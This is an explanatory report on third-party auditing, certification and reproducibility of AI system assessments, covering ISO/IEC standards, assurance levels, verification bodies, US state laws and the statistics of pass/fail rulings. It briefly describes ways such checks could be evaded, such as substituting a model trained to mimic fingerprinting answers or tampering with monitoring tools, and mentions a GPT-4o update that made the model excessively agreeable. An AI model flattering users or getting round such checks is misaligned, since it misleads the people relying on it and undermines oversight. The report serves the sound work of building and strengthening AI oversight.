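An *audit opinion* is an auditor's conclusion about whether an organization's claims are accurate or its conduct meets some standard. An auditor might correctly conclude that the agent's developer followed its own testing policy, even if that policy required only 80% accuracy.

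Specialists use "audit" in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a business's statements and records, and *assurance* also examines the processes that produced them. In the paper's version for AI, audits concentrate on a system's results, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers its development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes staff interviews and company decision-making in an audit, so Kim and colleagues would call much of the same work assurance. Readers can learn more from which of the seven parts a document contains than from its title.

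### Standards for testers and certifiers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for organizations that test and certify. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The four most relevant here cover the organizations' competence and conduct, and none sets a pass mark for an AI model.

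**ISO/IEC 17025** applies to testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory must act impartially, employ competent staff, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, and keep records detailed enough to repeat a test under conditions close to the original. If it reports that an item passes or fails, it must document its decision rule. A laboratory that develops its own method must also *validate* it, which means confirming that it suits its intended use. Most AI evaluations would probably need this step, because few standard methods exist.

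**ISO/IEC 17065** applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and is the closest match to the insurer's case. The certifier collects evidence, reviews it and then decides whether to certify. The people who decide must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier cannot design or sell the products it certifies, or advise clients on them. It may send the testing to an outside laboratory, but it remains responsible for the decision. Clients must report changes that might affect whether the product still meets the requirements, and the certifier then decides whether to evaluate it again.

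**ISO/IEC 17043** is for providers of *proficiency tests*, which check laboratories by having them all measure the same thing. For example, a provider could send six laboratories the same open-weight model and 1,000 questions. If five reported scores between 70% and 72% and the sixth reported 61%, the sixth would have to look for a fault, such as a badly configured chat template. The provider must ensure that all the laboratories receive equivalent material, which would be hard with a commercial model because its behavior may vary between hosting services and over time.

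Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for individual evaluators too. Organizers could hide some of the tests among an evaluator's ordinary cases, which would show whether good performance carries over into routine work. But passing shows only that an evaluator can apply a method properly. The method might still be unsuitable for the claim it is supposed to support.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. An AI management system is an organization's set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for managing its work with AI. The requirements for the management system itself are in ISO/IEC 42001.

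An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so it is not evidence of what a model can do. A company that makes a simple spam filter could hold the same certificate as one that makes a frontier coding agent. Either company could also switch to a much more capable model and keep the certificate, as long as it continued to manage its AI work properly. For the same reason, a certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has not shown that it can run capability evaluations.

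The certificate may still help an auditor decide how far to trust a company's other evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who is responsible for what, how staff produce internal documents and what incentives the people writing them have. However, Kim and colleagues group ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organizations mainly use to govern themselves, and consider outside assessment more trustworthy.

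### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies that develop frontier AI. The auditors would use confidential information to check the companies' safety and security claims and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. Because these audits could vary greatly in depth, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | Example conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
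|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's interface, and some internal information | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper system access, internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its release procedure, and its capability results held up when auditors repeated them | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
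| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, logs, decisions and staff | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

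The assurance level indicates how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. Because they could reproduce every result on the wrong model, they also check that the model they are auditing is the one the company has deployed, by looking for statistical patterns in the outputs.

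Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

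Evaluators' independence has improved more slowly than their access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to bringing independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues reported in November that disputes over publishing findings were already threatening the evaluators' independence. AAL-2 would require disclosed terms of engagement and limits on auditors moving between auditing and industry jobs.

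#### Correct findings that mislead

A finding can be correct about the system auditors examined and still mislead someone who applies it more widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, auditors might approve a company's main product without knowing about an internal research model with broader permissions. The product they approved could also become riskier if the company later gave it a new tool or relaxed a filter, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

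Parts that are safe individually may be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still contribute to harm as part of an agent that takes many small steps. A company could also secure its public interface but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the company's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance. This would reduce abstraction errors, but auditors would need much more evidence. Several of the proposal's many coauthors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the growth of auditing. That does not make their account of the errors less plausible.

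### Independent verification organizations

An *independent verification organization* (IVO) would be a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified requirements. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans for IVOs focus too much on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. They want IVOs to also evaluate AI systems in everyday use, and to attach each finding to a particular service or decision process rather than to a developer, model family or brand.

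Two organizations might use the same model, one to screen job applicants and the other to draft emails. The screening tool may need an independent evaluation even if the email tool doesn't. A favorable finding on the screening tool would not automatically apply to another employer with different applicants and a different hiring process.

#### The recorded boundary

Each finding would hold only within a boundary that the IVO records. The record would cover:

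- the version of the system, its components and its important connections to other software
- its purpose, its permitted and excluded uses, and the setting in which it operates
- the people who use it, the people it may affect, and who has the authority to make decisions
- the data, outside tools and other systems that influence its results
- the controls and human oversight that the finding takes into account
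- anything the IVO did not examine, and how that limits the conclusion

The IVO would have to review its finding whenever the developer updated the model. Leading laboratories release models about every two months on average, so a service that always adopted the latest model might need six reviews a year. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. To keep the work manageable, they propose reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

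The two proposals examine different things, but they are compatible. An employer choosing a hiring tool needs to know how it treats applicants, which an audit of the developer's data centers would not reveal. A government worried about stolen models would learn little from an evaluation of the hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of developers need to be combined with assessments of particular uses. They also argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

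#### How an IVO would reach a finding

Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO write a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The IVO would document any later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. The plan would serve the same purpose as preregistration.

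The IVO would then decide whether the system meets the requirements, but not whether anyone may use it. Kalkar and colleagues describe its findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would determine the consequences. For example, a buyer who wanted a higher standard than the official one might reject a system that passed.

The body that approves IVOs, which need not be part of government, would approve each one only for particular kinds of work. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a system's hacking abilities. It could bring in specialists, but one organization would have to remain responsible for the finding.

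An evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory fund that companies pay into, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluator. Evaluators would not earn more for a favorable result or for finding more faults. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment only at AAL-3 and above.

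Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, and they too have an interest in the field's expansion. Their funding plan would at least prevent evaluators from competing to please the companies they assess, although it would need new legislation and new institutions.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

No US state yet requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. Illinois will be the first to do so, starting in 2028. The other main measures set up a voluntary system or depend on companies' promises.

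#### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it doesn't treat the state's approval of an IVO as an endorsement of any AI system.

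An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This safeguard is weaker than a pooled fund because the company can still choose its evaluator.

Earlier versions of the bill came much closer to creating a certification system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they would have let private organizations certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met the requirements. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

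#### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

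The law firm Akerman says the audits are meant to check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that a developer's published safety framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and risks from using models internally, but a company may still have considerable freedom to decide how strict its commitments are. A favorable audit would mean that the company did what it had promised. Two companies could both receive one even if their models had very different capabilities and safeguards.

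#### The EU code of practice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's reproducibility requirement is in Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act, or they can show it another way.

The requirement concerns the quality of evaluations, so meeting it is not certification. A company could run a valid, reproducible evaluation and find that its model has dangerous abilities. The evaluation would still meet the requirement, and someone would then have to decide whether the company's safeguards were sufficient.

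#### The White House accord

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the auditors will monitor model safety, and the companies will also form internal teams to do so. The companies had signed the underlying accord in September, but it set no dates.

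Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start before they have any agreed standards to apply. The standards will also be internal, so a good result may not mean the same thing at each company.

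#### Pilots and proposals

Kalkar and colleagues list several other measures. Connecticut enacted a pilot program in May 2026 in which up to five IVOs can assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Ohio's proposed license would let an IVO choose which risks to assess, so two licensed organizations might examine the same system for different risks.

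### Missing criteria and methods

Both proposals depend on standards that are largely missing. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful safety and security standards to judge companies against. Kalkar and colleagues note that lawmakers have not fully established or harmonized the criteria for IVOs, and that no institutions yet exist to certify the competence of AI evaluators or establish the validity of their methods. NIST AI 800-2 offers draft advice on running benchmarks, but evaluators would still need pass marks from another source.

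Writing down criteria is possible, at least for ordinary AI systems. Kim and colleagues developed a framework with best practices for each stage of a system's life, interview questions and a report template. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. Using the framework, they found problems specific to each system. They did not test whether better scores on the criteria lead to better results for the people affected, and neither tool was a frontier model.

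Validating the methods is likely to take longer. In other fields, regulators expect evidence that a test can support the decision based on it. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for data showing that laboratory procedures for testing drugs are suitable for their purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing their predictions with experimental results. A similar study of the insurer's agent might compare its accuracy on test claims and on real claims over several months. If the agent scored 97% on the test and 85% in use, the certifier would need a different test.

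Such a comparison is much harder for rare catastrophes, because evaluators cannot wait for enough of them to occur. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can complete some of the steps in a cyberattack. Experts may disagree about how much a model's success on those steps would increase the danger, and a narrow confidence interval around the score would not resolve that disagreement.

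Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving IVOs in stages. For now, the approving body could check an organization's technical expertise, its knowledge of the relevant field and its quality controls. It could require validated methods once they become available. Until then, an IVO should disclose when it has no sufficiently reliable way to answer a question, even if the client wants a certificate.

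## What it takes to reproduce a certification finding

To reproduce a certification finding, a second assessor applies the same requirements to the same system and checks whether they reach the same ruling. They can review the first assessor's evidence, test the system again, or both. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that NIST's draft benchmark guidance does not cover certification, which adds pass/fail thresholds, a chain of custody for evidence, and evaluators independent of the company.

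| | Benchmark result | Certification finding |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The tasks, scoring rule and code, while the models vary | The system, its safeguards, the requirements and the decision rule, while the assessor may vary |
| Who may see the evidence | Ideally anyone, except for secret questions | The assessor, the company, an overseer and any reviewer |
| What counts as agreement | Scores no further apart than chance would explain | The same ruling, on grounds that a reviewer accepts |
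| Who must be independent | Nobody, although outside checks are more convincing | The assessor from the company, and the reviewer from both |
| How disputes end | Researchers publish criticisms and corrections, and may never agree | A review panel or arbitrator decides |
| When the result lapses | Never, for the version tested | On a set date, or when the system or its use changes materially |

An error that affects every model equally, such as a faulty scorer taking three points off every score, doesn't change a benchmark's ranking. But a certifier who used that scorer to check that systems score below a capability limit would pass some that should fail.

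Most faults in a test of dangerous abilities, such as a broken tool or an unsuitable setting, lower the model's score. This makes the model look safer than it is, so the company has little reason to complain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. On hacking tasks, one model's success rate fell significantly at higher temperatures, while the other's did not. An assessor who chose a high temperature could therefore have underestimated the first model's abilities.

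Many benchmark practices apply unchanged to certification. The assessor should record exact versions of the tasks and code, keep full run records, repeat runs, report the uncertainty and write the analysis plan before testing. If the tasks change between two assessments, the assessor can use anchor models to check whether the old pass mark is still equally strict. The assessor should also run a sensitivity analysis, mainly to check whether any reasonable choice would reverse the ruling. Full publication is often impossible because the evidence may be dangerous or commercially secret.

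### How agreeing scores can produce opposite rulings

Suppose a model may be released by its developer only if the model succeeds on less than 20% of hazardous tasks. To allow for chance, the rule requires the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate to be below 20%. This bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors. Each run uses a new random sample of tasks from a large pool, and the standard error is 2 percentage points.

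The first assessor measures 17%. The upper bound is 17 + 1.645 × 2 = 20.3%, so the model fails. A second assessor reruns the test and measures 15%. The bound is now 18.3%, so the model passes.

The two measurements agree well. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more about half the time. The rulings differ because a model passes only if it scores below 16.7%, and the two scores are on opposite sides of that threshold.

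The next table shows how often a model with a given true success rate would pass, and how often two assessors would reach different rulings on it. In the last two columns, each assessor averages four runs, which halves the standard error to 1 point.

| True success rate | Passes, one run | Assessors disagree, one run each | Passes, four runs | Assessors disagree, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
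| 12% | 99% | 2% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 14% | 91% | 16% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 16% | 64% | 46% | 99% | 2% |
| 18% | 26% | 38% | 64% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Repeated trials make assessors much less likely to disagree about a model with a true rate of 16%. For a model at 18%, they make disagreement slightly more likely, because the line between passing and failing moves up to 18.4%. More testing narrows the range of models that assessors are likely to disagree about, but some models will always be close to the line.

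The extra runs also need new tasks. When Seah and colleagues had agents attempt the same hacking tasks ten times in the joint test, the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

Either the developer or the rule can provide a margin. A developer who gets the true rate down to 12% can expect almost any competent assessor to confirm the pass. The rule's own margin of 3.3 points protects the public from lucky scores, but it also means that a model with a true rate of 18%, which meets the underlying requirement, fails about three single-run tests in four.

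A certifier can also add a third result between "pass" and "fail". The first assessor's score of 17% left open the possibility that the model exceeds the limit, but did not show that it does. The rule could reserve "fail" for scores above 23.3%, where the one-sided lower bound exceeds 20%, and use "insufficient evidence" for scores between passing and failing. A score of 17% would then lead to a larger test. Two assessors would give one pass and one fail at most about once in 200 pairs of tests. The developer would still have to wait for a pass before releasing the model.

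The rule has to state in advance how many runs to do and how to combine them. Averaging the two scores gives 16%, with a standard error of 1.4 points and an upper bound of 18.3%, so the model passes. This is a fair result if the plan always called for two runs. If the assessor adds the second run only after a failure, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% has an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the company can take five separate tests and use any pass, that chance rises to 23%.

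### Identifying the tested system

A second assessor needs an exact description of what the first one tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in this description the system prompts, tools, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware, as well as the model's weights.

Whether safeguards are on is especially important for a hazardous-task suite. A model might score 15% with its misuse filter on and 60% with it off, and both scores could be correct. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also test versions without safeguards, to show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. If the certification limit is 20%, the finding has to specify which version that limit applies to.

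The assessor also needs proof that the public is using the system that was tested. Assessors often test a model before its release, and the company may change it afterward. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

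Certifiers can't rely on providers' own identifiers to detect a change of model. OpenAI's older interface labels each response with a code, system_fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 responses under each of six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. The code reflects the servers and software as well as the weights, so a change in it could mean routine maintenance rather than a new model.

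*Behavioral fingerprinting* lets an assessor check for changes to a model without the provider's cooperation. The assessor sends a set of prompts, records the pattern of answers and later checks whether the service still answers the same way. This can reveal accidental changes, but a provider who recognized the prompts could train a new model to imitate the old answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a method in which a trusted auditor keeps the verification material secret and examines only the reasoning summaries that users see.

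*Attestation* offers stronger proof but needs the provider's help. The model runs on protected hardware, which calculates hashes of the weights and software and signs them. If the hashes match those in the certificate, the user is dealing with the certified system. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that covers both the test and later use:

1. The company and the assessor load the encrypted model, test code and questions into the protected hardware.
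2. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of all three.
3. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When someone uses the model later, the hardware confirms that it is the model that got that result.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a GPU without this protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. The prototype also had to use a compressed version of a small Llama model, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, while a higher-precision version scored 58.9%. That difference could easily change the ruling in the invented case, so a finding on a compressed model should not automatically apply to the full one.

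In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that hardware was one to four years away from reliably proving that a company had trained, tested and deployed the same model. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot has since shown that protected evaluations can work on a small commercial model. Until companies can do this with their largest models, a regulator has to repeat assessments on a fixed schedule or accept that people may be using an uncertified system. Brundage and colleagues add that experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

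### Custody, working papers and judgments

*Custody of evidence* means controlling the evidence and recording who held it, when, and what they did with it. In an AI assessment, the evidence includes the tasks, run records, grading decisions and notes from interviews with the company. An assessor can hash the files as soon as testing ends, store copies that the company cannot alter, and log everyone who opens them.

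Matching hashes would show a second assessor that the files are unchanged, but not that they were originally complete, so the record should also list crashed and discarded runs. Even an attested result does not replace these records. For example, the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues releases only one overall result, which a second assessor could verify but not re-score.

An assessor's *working papers* explain how the evidence led to the ruling. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning so that another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. They make an exception for evaluation techniques that are unique to the auditor. This protects the auditor's methods, but it might mean that nobody else can repeat the decisive test. An oversight body could reduce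 this problem by inspecting such tests itself.

The papers should also explain each difficult judgment, because on a suite of a few hundred tasks, the difference between 17% and 15% is a handful of answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions that would work except for one missing step. One assessor might count this as a success because a knowledgeable reader could fill the gap, while another might count it as a failure. If both write down their reasons, a reviewer can examine the disputed answers instead of arguing about the total.

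*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used a procedure that certifiers could adopt. Its three authors compared AI companies' reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. For most evaluations, two of them worked independently, recording the details that supported each judgment and a short rationale. All three then met to settle the result, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to object.

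Assessors should make their own judgments before they see anyone else's. In one part of the joint test, people checking whether agents had behaved safely could consult the verdicts of two AI judges while they worked. This may have made them agree with the AI judges more often.

### How closely assessors agree

Proficiency tests set a target value and a limit on how far a laboratory's result may be from it. An interlaboratory comparison can compare the laboratories' results only with each other. Medical testing has used both for many years.

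HbA1c, a blood test used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, has a well-established proficiency test. The College of American Pathologists sends laboratories five samples three times a year. According to *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026), the target values come from repeated measurements with eight reference methods. Since January 2025, US rules have required results to be within 8% of the target, and the College requires the laboratories it accredits to be within 6% (NGSP, 2026).

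Even under the stricter limit, two laboratories could both pass the proficiency test and put the same patient on opposite sides of the cut-off for diabetes. Doctors generally use an HbA1c of 6.5% as that cut-off. If a sample's target value is 6.8%, a laboratory can report anything from about 6.4% to 7.2% and stay within the limit.

#### The same plastic, toxic and not toxic

Gruber and Nickel (2023), in *Toxic or not toxic?*, found much greater disagreement about whether materials used in medical devices harm cells. They sent 52 laboratories identical samples of two plastics, expecting the polyethylene to be harmless and the PVC to be toxic. Under the standard ISO 10993-5, a material is toxic if it reduces cell viability by more than 30%.

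| Result | Share of the 52 laboratories |
|---|---|
| Found the polyethylene non-toxic | 92% |
| Found the PVC toxic | 62% |
| Classified both as expected | 58% |

Before the study, one laboratory had tested the PVC ten times and found an average reduction in viability of 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Across the 52 laboratories, the average was 43%, the standard deviation was 30 points, and the results ranged from 0% to 100%. One laboratory's consistent results predicted other laboratories' results very poorly.

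The choices that the standard leaves to laboratories explained the differences in results better than accreditation did. The standard lets laboratories decide how long to expose the cells, with a minimum of 24 hours. All six laboratories that exposed them for at least 70 hours found the PVC toxic, compared with 16 of the 36 that used the minimum. Of the 52 laboratories, 47 had accreditation or a certificate of good practice, and the other five had a similar mix of results on the PVC. At least two laboratories probably mixed up their samples.

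The standard's 30% threshold already included an allowance for measurement uncertainty. That allowance was enough for all 12 laboratories in an earlier comparison to classify three other materials correctly, but it was not enough for the PVC.

The same thing could happen in the hazardous-task case. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and assessors' choices of scaffold and settings contribute 3, the total is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. A model would then have to score below 14.1% to pass with the same confidence. Using four times as many tasks would raise that threshold only to 14.8%. A more detailed test procedure would help more because it would reduce the variation between assessors.

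#### Agreement between AI evaluators

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that the scoring built into tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and an AI judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of 2,160 agent runs. When the AI judge assessed a run twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time.

Percentages like these can also make agreement look better than it is. If two assessors each pass 90% of systems at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two assessors agreed on 91% of systems, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A good comparison also needs systems that should fail. If Gruber and Nickel had sent out only polyethylene, the laboratories would have seemed reliable.

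The joint test by government institutes is the closest AI equivalent to these medical studies, but it had a different aim. For the hacking tasks, the institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings to see how they affected the results.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this exercise and the two published before it, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the latest one, Kenya's institute wrote tasks, translated material and helped with the analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. These exercises are therefore weak evidence of how closely the institutes would agree if each carried out the same assessment alone. A proper proficiency test would give each institute the same system and requirements, then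 compare their scores and rulings.

### Findings the public cannot check

An assessor cannot safely publish a suite of hazardous tasks, and the records may contain a company's secrets. The public then has to take the finding on trust, which is a serious disadvantage because only a few people could check a confidential assessment for mistakes. Outsiders have found problems in METR's analysis that METR had missed, and they could do so because the data was public.

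One way to check a finding is to have another qualified body review the work. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, a company could dispute a finding before a panel of assessors who took no part in the original evaluation. A separate arbitrator would make binding decisions about access to information. Unresolved disagreements about a finding would remain visible in the record. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

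These procedures are better at correcting unfair failures than mistaken passes, because a company is unlikely to challenge a favorable finding. Someone therefore has to check undisputed findings too. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to examine a random selection of evaluations, as well as those with high stakes or credible complaints. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the assessor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An assessor with serious or repeated faults could not take new work while the oversight body reviewed its approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which a separate auditor with equivalent access repeats the whole audit.

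Another reply is that confidentiality can be partial. Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of reporting, and the table shows how they apply to the invented case.

| Report | Main recipients | What they could learn about the hazardous-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The company and the oversight body, plus a regulator or court if the company must take corrective action | Every run, score and judgment |
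| Case-specific findings | The arbitrator or review panel | The disputed part, such as how to score incomplete instructions |
| Findings for deployment and use | Companies that build on the model, and insurers | Whether the tested safeguards match the ones in their product |
| Anonymous, combined findings | Standards bodies, researchers who validate methods, and policymakers | How often particular faults occur across many assessments |
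| Public statement | Everyone | The scope, result and limitations |

The public statement could also include the decision rule, the number of tasks, the score and the standard error without revealing any task. Anyone could then calculate the 20.3% upper bound and confirm that a score of 17% fails. They would still have to trust the assessor about the quality of the tasks and the grading.

Review and oversight work only if the reviewers are independent. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and that many share professional networks and views about AI risk with company staff. A second assessor from the same circle might easily repeat the first one's mistake. Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires the ability to run and repeat tests over time. A reviewer who relies on the company for access or computing power could lose it after an unwelcome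 finding.

The best evidence the public could have is a record of how often independent reviewers confirm confidential findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular public reports on audit quality, including how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The record would need to be fairly long. If reviewers repeated 20 randomly chosen assessments and confirmed every ruling, the share of all assessments they would overturn could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 assessments with every ruling confirmed, that upper limit would fall to 3%, but with so few frontier developers, reaching 100 could take years.
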